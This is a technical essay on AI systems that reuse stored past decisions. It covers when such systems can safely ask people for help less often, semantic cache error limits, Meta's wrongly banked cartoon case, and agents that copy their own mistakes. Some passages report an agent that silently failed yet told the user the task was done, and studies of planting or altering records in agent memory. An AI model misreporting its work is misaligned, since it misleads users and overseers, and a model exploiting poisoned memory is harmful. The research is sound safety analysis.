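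The fading accuracy score mainly increased delegation, with the model settling 5 to 8 percentage points more of the tickets, or 105 to 168 more per run. This was surprising because a score that favours recent evidence would be expected to catch a decline sooner and make the system more cautious. A likely reason is that the system makes many of its mistakes early, when the store is nearly empty, and fading makes those mistakes count for less. Fading made no clear difference to the error rate at the low level of drift. At the high level, it raised errors by about 0.9 points, although only one of the two comparisons remained statistically significant after correction.

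Small differences in the score also had large consequences. At the high level of drift, the average final scores of the four versions were all between 0.78 and 0.80. Yet both versions that discounted old cases ended every run in the autonomous state, while the versions that did not discount them ended 19 of 20 runs as challengers. A threshold of 0.78 or 0.82 might have produced quite different results.

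### How far the result carries

The staff were simulated and unusually good at handling challenges. They accepted a suggestion exactly when it matched the reference answer, so a challenge could correct a mistake but never overturn a correct decision. Real staff would sometimes give way when they were right. The simulated staff's perfect handling of challenges probably explains a good part of iRAG's success. At the high level of drift, the simulated staff working alone got 17.2% of tickets wrong and the simpler system got 14.0% wrong, so iRAG couldn't have reached around 10% just by moving tickets from one to the other.

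The system also relied on a CEO who was always right and who handled at least 800 of the 2,000 tickets, including all those that first filled the store. A real retailer has no infallible employee, and its first few hundred decisions may come from people still learning the policy.

The model can agree with ordinary staff and still be wrong. If the retailer changes its policy and the staff don't hear about it, they will keep giving the old answer, the model will keep matching them, and the agreement score will rise even though the answer is now wrong.

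The model that judged agreement also made mistakes. It accepted 247 of the 1,077 drafts that exactly repeated an answer the dataset labels as wrong. The reported error rates also depend on its judgements, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

### Agents that stop checking

iRAG's model at least had the option of abstaining. Other experiments suggest that past successes make language-model agents less likely to check anything.

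Xu and colleagues had agents do two small office tasks of the same kind, such as scheduling meetings, and changed one detail of the software between the two without announcing it. In one test, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new definition but still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the entry and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was done.

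Across six models, when the documentation was incomplete, agents succeeded every time if their experience was still valid, 63% of the time if they had no experience, and 23% of the time if their experience was outdated. When the documentation was complete, agents new to the task looked it up in 70% to 100% of the runs where they needed it, while experienced agents did so in at most 6%. With complete documentation, more experience also lowered the success rate after a change, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

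Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction appeared next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction appeared in the agents' general instructions. A retailer that changes its policy should therefore attach the current policy to each request instead of relying on a reminder in the general instructions.

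The most dependable remedy was to make the agent read back what the software had stored and fix any mismatch. This raised success to 91%, or 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls. It would help less at a refund desk, where the software can confirm that a customer was paid £30 but not whether the refund was owed.

Agents may also check the wrong things. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six inherited one-line memories and let them look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory ruled out a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the ban. The agents looked up the source of that memory about one time in five and obeyed the withdrawn rule in roughly three quarters of the runs.

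Showing agents the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not measurably change what they checked, but a one-sentence instruction did. In a version with three memories that stated a limit, Nakayashiki told the agents to check such memories first, and correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. The instruction worked so well partly because the outdated memory limited the most tempting option. If the outdated memory were a permission, like the kettle refund, the same instruction would lead agents to check other memories first.

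### Expiry dates, discounts and re-decision

Suppose the new courier contract starts on 1 June, and ten requests a day match the old kettle decision or copies of it. The retailer has three main ways to stop the outdated refunds.

The system can give every stored decision an expiry date, after which the next matching request goes to a person. With a 90-day limit, an outdated decision stays in use for 45 more days on average, which means 450 wrong refunds. If the desk regularly relies on 4,500 precedents, staff must renew 50 a day on top of the 100 requests they already handle. A 30-day limit cuts the wrong refunds to 150 but raises the renewals to 150 a day. Copies must keep the original's date, or the decision will never expire.

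Some decisions can stay valid longer than others. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) argue that any single decay rate either discards stable facts too soon or keeps short-lived ones too long. In their system, a language model estimates how perishable each memory is ($\pi$, from 0 to 1) and how long it will be useful ($\tau$). The memory's value after time $t$ is $V e^{-\pi t/\tau}$, where $V$ is its starting value, and the system eventually removes most memories whose value falls too low.

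A goodwill refund during a courier strike could fade within weeks, while a ruling on faulty goods could last for years. But a person or a model must guess the lifetime in advance, and a 30-day return rule looks permanent until the retailer changes it. Bhandari and colleagues report better results on questions about sequences of events but worse ones on tasks where a new fact replaces an old one, which are closer to a change of policy.

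Discounting by age takes less work, because nobody has to decide anything again, but it is crude, as iRAG's results show. Some versions could make matters worse. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a system in which important memories fade more slowly, and memories regain strength each time the system uses them. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists age, importance and frequency of use as three common grounds for forgetting. Under a rule that preserves frequently used memories, the outdated kettle decision would survive because the desk applies it ten times a day.

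The third way is to reopen decisions when something they depend on changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a system that does this with links between records. When new evidence arrives, a language model identifies which record it replaces. The system marks that record as superseded, then follows the links and marks the records that depended on it as needing verification or as useful only for history. On 300 questions about invented cases, the system answered 99% correctly, compared with 74% for plain similarity search and 78% for similarity search with a preference for recent records.

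Most of this improvement came not from the links but from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Accuracy fell to 83% without that step, but was still 96% without following the links. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, and each case had only six earlier memories. The links should matter more in a store of 36,500 records, where nobody can see all the affected decisions at once, but nobody has shown this yet.

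There is better evidence for updating records as soon as new information arrives, instead of waiting until the next customer asks. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that does this by deciding whether to keep, replace or retire each affected memory. It scored 68.0% on their test, while the same language model without it scored 8.7%.

Retired records also need to be kept out of the model's input. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small language models four statements, one of which held the current answer. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were irrelevant. When one of the three was an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for one model and 87.8% for the other, even though the instructions included the rule that later statements replaced earlier ones. The outdated answers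 often matched real-world facts that the models had probably learned in training, so the models may have been more likely to choose them than they would be to choose an old refund decision.

Hiding an old record instead of deleting it keeps it available for appeals. A customer who appeals in July against a refusal made in May is entitled to have the case judged under May's rules. In Wang and colleagues' test, a system that overwrote old memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

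The system can decide which version applies in a separate step, using an explicit rule. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) reports that having a model first list the candidate answers, and then applying a stated rule to the list, raised accuracy on simple questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This benefit was shown only for records with explicit version information, so the retailer would need to store which policy was in force when each decision was made. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, describes a similar case in which an agent handling a leave request finds an outdated policy page and a past exception for another employee. Under the framework, the current policy should apply, the outdated page should be quarantined, and any new exception should be referred to a person.

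A retailer could also judge stored decisions by their results instead of their age. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) update the estimated value of each memory according to whether using it led to success. Their method tracks the amount of evidence for each estimate, so one lucky success doesn't outrank 97 successes in 100 tries. But it requires feedback on whether each use succeeded, which a refund desk seldom gets.

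Re-decision is the best way for a retailer to handle its own policy changes, because the retailer knows when they happen and can require a list of affected decisions before a new policy takes effect. Re-decision won't help when the courier starts marking parcels in lockers as "delivered", because the retailer has no announcement to act on. An expiry date would at least bring one of those cases back to a person, who might ask where the parcel is.

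## Can a system ask for help less and less and remain safe?

iRAG asks people less often once its answers match theirs, but nothing in its design proves that this is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when such a proof is possible. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action and see what works. A retailer can't let software close customers' accounts to find out which of them were honest. The agent in this theory can instead ask a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows it what to do.

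In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as a customer's request. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent never sees payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

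The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs, so small risks build up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. *Regret* is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, a fixed rule that gives one action for each input. As $T$ grows, the expected regret must approach zero. The number of questions must also be *sublinear* in $T$, meaning the share of rounds with a question approaches zero. A refund desk that always escalates 100 of every 1,000 requests does not meet this condition. A desk that asks $\sqrt{T}$ questions in its first $T$ requests does meet it, since it asks 1,000 questions in the first million requests and only 9,000 in the next 99 million.

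Regret measures the agent against its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can have no regret and still cause disasters. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the system.

### Local generalization

The agent can learn about a new request only from the requests it has already asked about. The theory therefore assumes *local generalization*: there is a number $L$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

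$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The left-hand side is the change in payoff when the agent faces $x$ but does what the mentor would do for $x'$. The right-hand side is $L$ times the distance between the inputs. At the refund desk, if $x$ is the toaster and $x'$ is the kettle, the assumption limits how much harm the retailer can do by giving the toaster customer the kettle decision instead of asking staff.

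The limit may be loose. If the embeddings have length 1, a similarity of 0.94 is a distance of about 0.35, so with $L = 1$ the payoff could fall by as much as 0.35. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.01 at that distance, $L$ would have to be below 0.03.

### Why asking rarely fails in general

Local generalization alone is not enough to keep a system safe as it asks for help less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions has a worst-case expected regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

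The proof spreads the risk thinly over many unfamiliar situations. Suppose a million requests fall evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. The line has 30,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each decides which of two actions is safe there. With $L = 1$, the wrong action can carry a risk of up to 1 in 60,000, and half that on average. An answer about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent must guess in at least 29,000 of them and gets about 480,000 requests wrong. Each mistake carries little risk, but the agent has only about a 2% chance of surviving them all.

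### When it works

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern from one section to the next. The positive result rules out such mentors. It keeps local generalization and requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class of policies that the agent knows in advance. One of two further conditions must also hold:

- The class has a finite *VC dimension* and the inputs are *$\sigma$-smooth*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Inputs are $\sigma$-smooth if no group of them is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw.
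- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner, when the learner hears the right answer after every guess.

Suppose staff refund any parcel that was at least $c$ days late, and the system has to learn $c$. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule in it refunds a shorter delay and refuses a longer one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick a delay between the longest known refusal and the shortest known refund. The retailer would therefore need smooth inputs, and customers who invent delays to suit the cut-off may not provide them.

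The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that do not match the answer. It chooses policies according to these weights, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the mentor has not recommended the proposed action for any nearby input, which limits how severe each mistake can be through local generalization.

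For inputs on a line, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows like $T^{1/3}$ and the loss from each shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that would be 100 mistakes with a loss of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum of payoffs. A sum suits refunds better because a wrong payment costs the retailer £30 but does not end the business.

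### Heaven and Hell

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it ignores any harm an action causes by leading to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

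If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret over $T$ rounds is $T-1$. Some earlier research judged an agent only on the situations it reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs as well as possible, because no action there is better than any other. A retailer that wrongly closes an account faces a small version of this problem, because the customer leaves and the desk never receives the later requests that might have revealed the mistake.

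The 2025 paper proves that both the total regret and the number of questions can be sublinear in such environments. The conditions are much the same, except that local generalization must now apply to the probabilities of what happens next. The proof uses the earlier result and the fact that a wrong turn can reduce the total reward by at most about $T$. If the total chance of a wrong turn shrinks towards zero, the expected loss therefore grows more slowly than $T$. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, because only the average loss per round approaches zero.

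The agent may also need a lot of help. The bound on the number of questions in $T$ rounds grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the input. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million rounds for $n = 1$ and about 530,000 for $n = 10$. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and even with $n = 100$ the bound would not fall to one question in ten rounds until $10^{202}$ rounds had passed. Since this is an upper bound, a real system might ask far fewer questions, and Plaut and colleagues think that starting with a set of past decisions could help significantly. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

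### When similar requests need different answers

Suppose two customers complain that the courier was a week late, in messages that differ only in the order number. The tracking record supports the first customer and contradicts the second, so staff pay only the first. If the distance between the messages is 0.01 and the wrong decision lowers the payoff by 0.5, $L$ must be at least 50. With $L$ that large, the assumption puts no useful limit on any pair more than 0.02 apart, including the kettle and the toaster.

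Adding the tracking record to the data the system compares would separate these two customers, but sharp cut-offs would still cause trouble. If the shop counts 30 days from delivery, it owes a refund on day 30 but not on day 31, although the requests are nearly identical. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. That is true, but a retailer who knows the cut-off could write it down as a rule.

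The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$, but it must measure distances correctly in a suitable encoding. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### A threshold for each stored answer

Research on *semantic caches* has already produced usable thresholds. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them for questions with similar meanings, which saves model calls rather than a person's time. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined matches from 45,000 classification prompts. Correct and incorrect matches had average similarities of 0.84 and 0.85, and the best threshold varied from 0.71 to 1.0 between stored entries. The data covered only matches that the system had selected for checking, which probably exaggerates the overlap. Even so, a single threshold like the refund desk's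 0.90 would work poorly for many entries.

Their system, vCache, learns a separate rule for each entry. The operator first sets a limit $\delta$ on the share of wrong answers. Whenever vCache sends a question to the model despite having a similar entry, it records the similarity $s$ and whether the stored answer would have been right. It then fits an S-shaped curve to that entry's records:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s - t)}}$$

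The stored answer has an even chance of being right at similarity $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the curve. Because the records are few, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate $\alpha$ of the chance that the stored answer is right. It asks the model with probability

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{\delta}{1 - \alpha}$$

and otherwise reuses the answer. With a limit of 1% and an $\alpha$ of 95%, it asks 80% of the time. It reuses the answer in the other 20% of cases and is wrong in up to 5% of those, which makes 1% overall. Once $\alpha$ reaches 99%, it always reuses the answer.

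Schroeder and colleagues prove that each answer is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the questions are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and S-shaped curves describe how similarity relates to correctness. In their tests, errors stayed below the limit. On a benchmark of chat prompts, vCache with a 2% limit reused answers for 41% of prompts and got 0.5% of all prompts wrong. A fixed threshold of 0.99 reused answers for 37% and got 2.5% wrong.

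Later systems, such as *MVR-cache* (2026), which uses a learned measure of similarity, reuse more answers under the same limit. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) found that, on three sets of prompts in random order, vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed, partly because it never reuses an entry with fewer than four recorded comparisons. At the refund desk, staff would have to decide at least four more requests like the one about the kettle before the system could reuse that decision.

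Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, pools the evidence from paraphrases of the same question and becomes stricter about reusing answers when its estimated errors exceed the limit. It reused answers 40% more often than vCache on those prompts and stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of data and limit. vCache exceeded the limit in one combination, by up to 43%, when prompts arrived sorted by category. On the same sorted prompts, a threshold set on the first tenth of the data and then frozen produced up to 18 times the permitted errors.

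### What the error limit leaves out

The limit applies to all requests, including those the system sends onward, so the system can meet it even when a high share of its reused answers are wrong. In Cui and colleagues' test on web searches with a 1% limit, vCache reused answers for only 3.5% of queries. Errors affected 0.41% of all queries, so about 12% of the reused answers were wrong. A retailer should therefore also limit the share of reused decisions that are wrong.

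The total number of permitted errors also grows for as long as the system runs. At 1,000 requests a day, a 1% limit permits ten wrong decisions a day. That may be acceptable for small refunds, but it falls far short of the theory's requirement that the total risk of irreparable harm approach zero.

vCache counts an answer as right if it matches what the model would have said. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, tested a similar cache with a 2% limit on questions whose facts changed over time. The model alone answered 37.9% correctly, and with the cache it answered 37.7%. The cache had added few errors, but it had also preserved the model's own. If staff took the model's place, the limit would cover only disagreement with staff.

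Zhou and colleagues also prove that a safe system must keep asking if the right answers keep changing. The proof assumes that the system can judge each stored decision only by that decision's own checked results. After each change, the system needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\text{KL}$ checks before it can trust a decision, where $\delta$ is now the permitted chance of trusting a bad one and KL measures how well one check distinguishes a good decision from a bad one. With a $\delta$ of 1%, the system needs about 65 checks to distinguish a decision that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

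Suppose the relevant policy changes every 90 days on average, and staff check every matching request until there is enough evidence for the system to reuse the precedent without a check. If two such requests arrive each day, the checks take about a month, and staff decide at least 30% of these requests in the long run. If one request arrives each week, staff decide about 99%. Pooling evidence across similar precedents, as Surplus does, could lower these figures, but only if those precedents are either all valid or all invalid at any given time.

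### What a retailer can check

The retailer can measure the rate of wrong reuse without assuming the S-shaped curve or an unchanging distribution. Staff decide a random sample of the requests the system would have settled, and the retailer compares their answers with the system's. Cui and colleagues prove that such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the errors, whatever order the requests arrive in. The estimate depends on the staff answering correctly, so they need to see the tracking record as well as the customer's message.

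The curve is harder to check. Schroeder and colleagues plot it for all entries combined and for the two entries with the most data, which had 42 and 33 recorded comparisons. Most refund precedents will never collect that many. The retailer can compare this month's requests with last month's, but it will discover a change only after the requests have arrived. Customers could cause such a change if they learn that mentioning a late courier brings an instant refund.

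Other assumptions can be disproved but not confirmed. If no rule in the known class fits the staff's decisions, the retailer knows the class is wrong, but a good fit so far doesn't show that it is right. Staff can also find pairs of similar requests that need different decisions, but they can't test every pair or every fact that the system fails to record.

The retailer must also trust its staff to make safe decisions, because all these guarantees are relative to the decisions of whoever answers the system's questions. When a single mistake may be irreparable, as in closing an account, none of these assumptions is certain enough to justify reusing past decisions, and the retailer should send every case to a person.

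## How does one wrong decision spread?

When a person decides a case wrongly, the system can repeat the mistake in every later case that matches the original. If the system also stores its own decisions as new cases, it can copy the mistake from those too.

### Counting the damage

A retailer's refund clerk approves a refund that the policy does not allow, and the system stores the approval and reuses it for matching requests. If 40 requests a day match it and nobody notices for 30 days, the retailer pays 40 × 30 = 1,200 wrong refunds. At £30 each, they cost £36,000, compared with £30 for the original mistake. Most wrong records do far less harm because few requests match them.

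This count assumes that the system compares every request with the original record. If the system also stores each refund as a new case, it holds 1,200 copies by the end of the month, and a copy can match requests that the original could not.

The similarity threshold limits only one step at a time. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle $\theta$ of about 26 degrees between two embeddings. If a copy lies 26 degrees from the original and a new request lies another 26 degrees from the copy, the request can be up to 52 degrees from the original, which is a similarity of only

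$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1 = 2(0.90)^2 - 1 = 0.62$$

The desk sent the kettle request to staff because its best match scored 0.71. In the worst case, though, a single copied decision could lead the desk to settle a request that is even less similar to the original. If the steps change unrelated features, similarity to the original is 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three, both below the threshold. For example, the kettle decision might be copied to a request about a toaster whose buyer blames the courier, then to one about a lamp whose buyer says everything "took ages", and then to one about a rug whose buyer was on holiday.

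If copies spread the mistake to 5% more requests each day, the 40 daily matches would grow to about 165 by the thirtieth day, for a total of about 2,660 wrong refunds instead of 1,200. The 5% is only an illustration, and the growth would slow once the copies reached requests that closely match correct decisions. A simple precaution is to compare each new request only with decisions a person made, never with copies, so that the threshold limits how far a request can differ from the original decision.

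### The Colombian police cartoon

The best public account of a stored human mistake is the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The Board reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, about which posts to remove. Meta must follow the Board's verdict on a post, but not its general recommendations.

Meta stores resolved cases in Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers find an image that breaks a rule, they can send it for banking. Software turns the image into a hash and files it in a bank for a specific policy, such as hate speech. Meta chooses whether the software deletes a matching post, covers it with a warning screen, or leaves it alone if the bank lists harmless images. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search posts already on the site. For the policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, two reviewers must agree before an image enters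 a bank.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police, with three uniformed figures beating a person on the ground and a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The comment stayed up for 16 months, until Meta's software removed it in January 2022 because the cartoon matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

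A human reviewer had entered the cartoon in the bank by mistake. The software had matched the image correctly, so the error was in the stored decision. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time under its policy on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

Other users had posted the same cartoon and had it removed too. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The users who won had little reason to take the matter further because their posts were back, and the case that reached the Board came from one of the five who lost.

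Meta's systems flag banked images that attract many successful appeals, and they alerted an engineering team to the cartoon around the time of the removal. When the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had passed the alert to anyone responsible for review. Meta then restored the remaining posts and reversed users' penalties.

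After a lengthy process to verify the total number of removals, Meta barred the Board from publishing it, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board said the number was significant even for a company of Meta's size. There were 4,300 removals if one affected user in 20 appealed, and 43,000 if one in 200 did.

The comment was 16 months old when it disappeared, so the system was probably checking existing posts against the bank. A new entry can then affect years of old posts before the first appeal arrives, whereas a mistake at the refund desk spreads only as fast as new requests come in.

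### Why two reviewers were not enough

The reviewers who handled the appeals got the cartoon wrong in 5 of 215 cases, or 2.3%. If two reviewers with that error rate judged harmless images independently, both would be wrong about one image in 1,850. That is a good safeguard for a single image, but a company that checked 100,000 harmless images this way would still add about 54 of them to its bank, and the software could then remove every copy of each.

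Reviewers' mistakes are also probably not independent, since two reviewers with the same guidance and the same few seconds to look may well make the same mistake. Meta attributed the entry to a single reviewer, and the Board does not explain how the image passed a check that requires two.

A two-person rule at the refund desk would double the work on the 100 requests that staff decide each day. It would take less work to ask for a second opinion only when a stored decision is about to be reused for, say, the tenth time. The retailer would then risk nine wrong refunds on each bad record but spend no extra time on records that few requests match.

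### What Meta changed

The Oversight Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that attract many successful appeals, to limit how long a wrongly banked image stays in use after someone flags it, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first two in part and declined the third, according to its 2022 page *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which it updated in June 2023.

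Meta said some of its teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses a group of banked images so that people can review them again after a small number of successful appeals, provided that these make up a reasonable share of all appeals. The company was also testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for patterns in what causes wrong matches. When staff find that a banked image is harmless, they move it to an "ignore" bank so that the software leaves later copies alone. For some established banks, teams pull entries with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours for possible review. Meta did not promise a single time limit because different teams run the banks under different rules.

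A circuit breaker based on successful appeals would probably have caught the mistake about the cartoon, since 98% of the appeals succeeded. It probably wouldn't catch the retailer's 1,200 wrong refunds, because nobody would appeal against them.

Meta withheld error rates because, it said, matching is one part of a larger system in which a later step may correct an earlier mistake. Appeals did correct the mistake for 210 users. But until the Oversight Board took up the case, those corrections did not change the bank or help users who never appealed. An error rate for the bank itself would have measured the part of the process that failed. The Board also reported that Meta did not measure its banks' accuracy under each policy and had only assessments that usually covered one bank at a time.

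Meta's progress report on the second half of 2025 lists the recommendation on time limits as complete, though implemented only in part. In a later case, about symbols used by dangerous organisations, the Board asked for a system to detect sudden spikes in wrongful removals, like the one it said Meta had created after the cartoon case. Meta replied that it would keep using its existing system for flagging banks that may be producing false matches, and that it was still assessing the request. It also reported a general shift from automated detection towards user reports, and the first version of a measure of how often its enforcement is correct. It promised to share performance data with the Board as the measure develops. Without public error rates, outsiders cannot tell how much less often the banks now make errors.

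Outsiders know little about how far a mistake can spread. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), an American advocacy group, noted in a comment to the Board that Meta also takes part in a hash database shared among technology companies. The group could not tell whether Meta kept that database separate from its own banks. If companies share a wrong entry, one reviewer's mistake can lead several platforms to remove posts.

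A hash makes some of the repair easy. Once Meta accepted that the cartoon was harmless, it could use the hash to find every identical image and reverse its removal. The retailer could do the same with its 1,200 refunds only if it had recorded which stored decision the system used for each one.

### Agents that store their own answers

The cartoon did not create new entries in the bank. Many language-model agents, by contrast, store their own work and consult it later. This lets them improve without training, but it can also lead them to repeat their own mistakes.

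*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three agents. The first writes computer code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, using four past cases for each question. The second plans the next few seconds of a car's path from one past case. The third identifies types of attack on networks of connected devices from three past cases. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

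The researchers compared four rules for adding records. Under the first, the agent added nothing. Under the second, it stored every answer. Under the third, a language model decided which answers to store. The fourth simulated a strict human reviewer with software that compared each answer with the known correct one and stored it only if it was right or, for driving, close enough. The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

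| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Automatic filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

The health-records agent did worse with 2,411 records than with its original 100. Since it stored every answer and only 13% were right, about 2,000 of its records must have been wrong by the end. The driving agent also did worse when it stored everything. For network attacks, the storage rules made little difference, and much of that difference could be due to chance.

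The automatic filter for health records used a crude test, storing an answer if the agent had signalled that the task was finished. More than half of the answers it added, at least 1,000, were wrong, yet the agent was more than twice as accurate as when it stored everything. A filter can therefore help a lot without being very accurate. The driving agent, however, did worse with its automatic filter than when it added nothing.

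The strict filter gave the best results everywhere, but it is hard to reproduce in practice because somebody would have to check every answer. A retailer that could do this would have little need for a case store. The refund desk could more easily store only the decisions that staff make. The store would then grow by 100 records a day instead of 1,000, and it would contain staff mistakes but not the system's copies of them.

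Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Today's models would get many more of the tasks right and so store fewer mistakes, which should reduce the damage from storing everything. But Xiong and colleagues found similar trends on the driving task with two stronger models of that period, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

### Why similar records are copied more closely

Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a task resembled the one in the retrieved record, the more closely its answer resembled the recorded answer. They call this *experience-following*.

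A likely explanation is that the software gives the model the old task and its answer as a worked example, and the model continues the pattern. If the new task differs in one detail, the model can fit the pattern well by repeating the old answer with that detail changed. If the tasks have little in common, the old answer does not fit, and the model has to work out more for itself. A wrong record therefore does the most harm in the cases most similar to it, which are also the cases where reuse looks safest.

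Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone does not prove copying. Two tests on the driving agent give better evidence. When the researchers replaced the retrieved answers with correct ones, performance improved at once, and the gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs widened over time under the "add everything" rule and the automatic filter. When they added random errors to the agent's starting records, its success rate fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

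The agent copies past answers more often as the store grows, because the nearest record tends to be more similar to the new case. If the agent stores its own answers, that record is also increasingly likely to be one it wrote. An attacker who can plant false records in the store can exploit this copying.

Deleting bad records can reverse some of the damage. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. When they used the strict check to score those results, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When they used the automatic judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because poor scoring sometimes causes good records to be deleted. A retailer that judged its stored decisions by complaints would similarly tend to delete correct refusals and keep wrong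 refunds.

*MemDoctor* (2026) found that when researchers altered facts in the memory of an agent that works with text and images, 80% of the altered facts were still there at the end of the conversation. The alterations raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other source for the fact, but 10 when another record or a stored image supported the right answer. A refund system has such a second source if it can check the courier's tracking data, but not if it can check only earlier decisions.

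### Mistakes that return after deletion

Many agents also turn their records into general lessons. At the refund desk, the software might read the late-delivery cases and write the rule "refund any late return if the customer blames the courier". The rule is wrong because it leaves out the tracking check. The retailer notices and deletes it, but the software still has hundreds of refunds in its records that it paid under the rule. The next time it looks for patterns, it finds these refunds and writes the rule again.

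Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. A faulty lesson $s_{\text{parent}}$ influences a run $e_j$, the run becomes part of the evidence $H$, and the evidence produces a new lesson with the same fault:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

One study compared ways of using memory with three language models on three sets of tasks (simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments). Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, agents without memory succeeded 41% of the time. Agents that stored only records of what they had done reached 54%, while those that stored lessons, with or without the records, reached 49%. Adding lessons to the records lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations.

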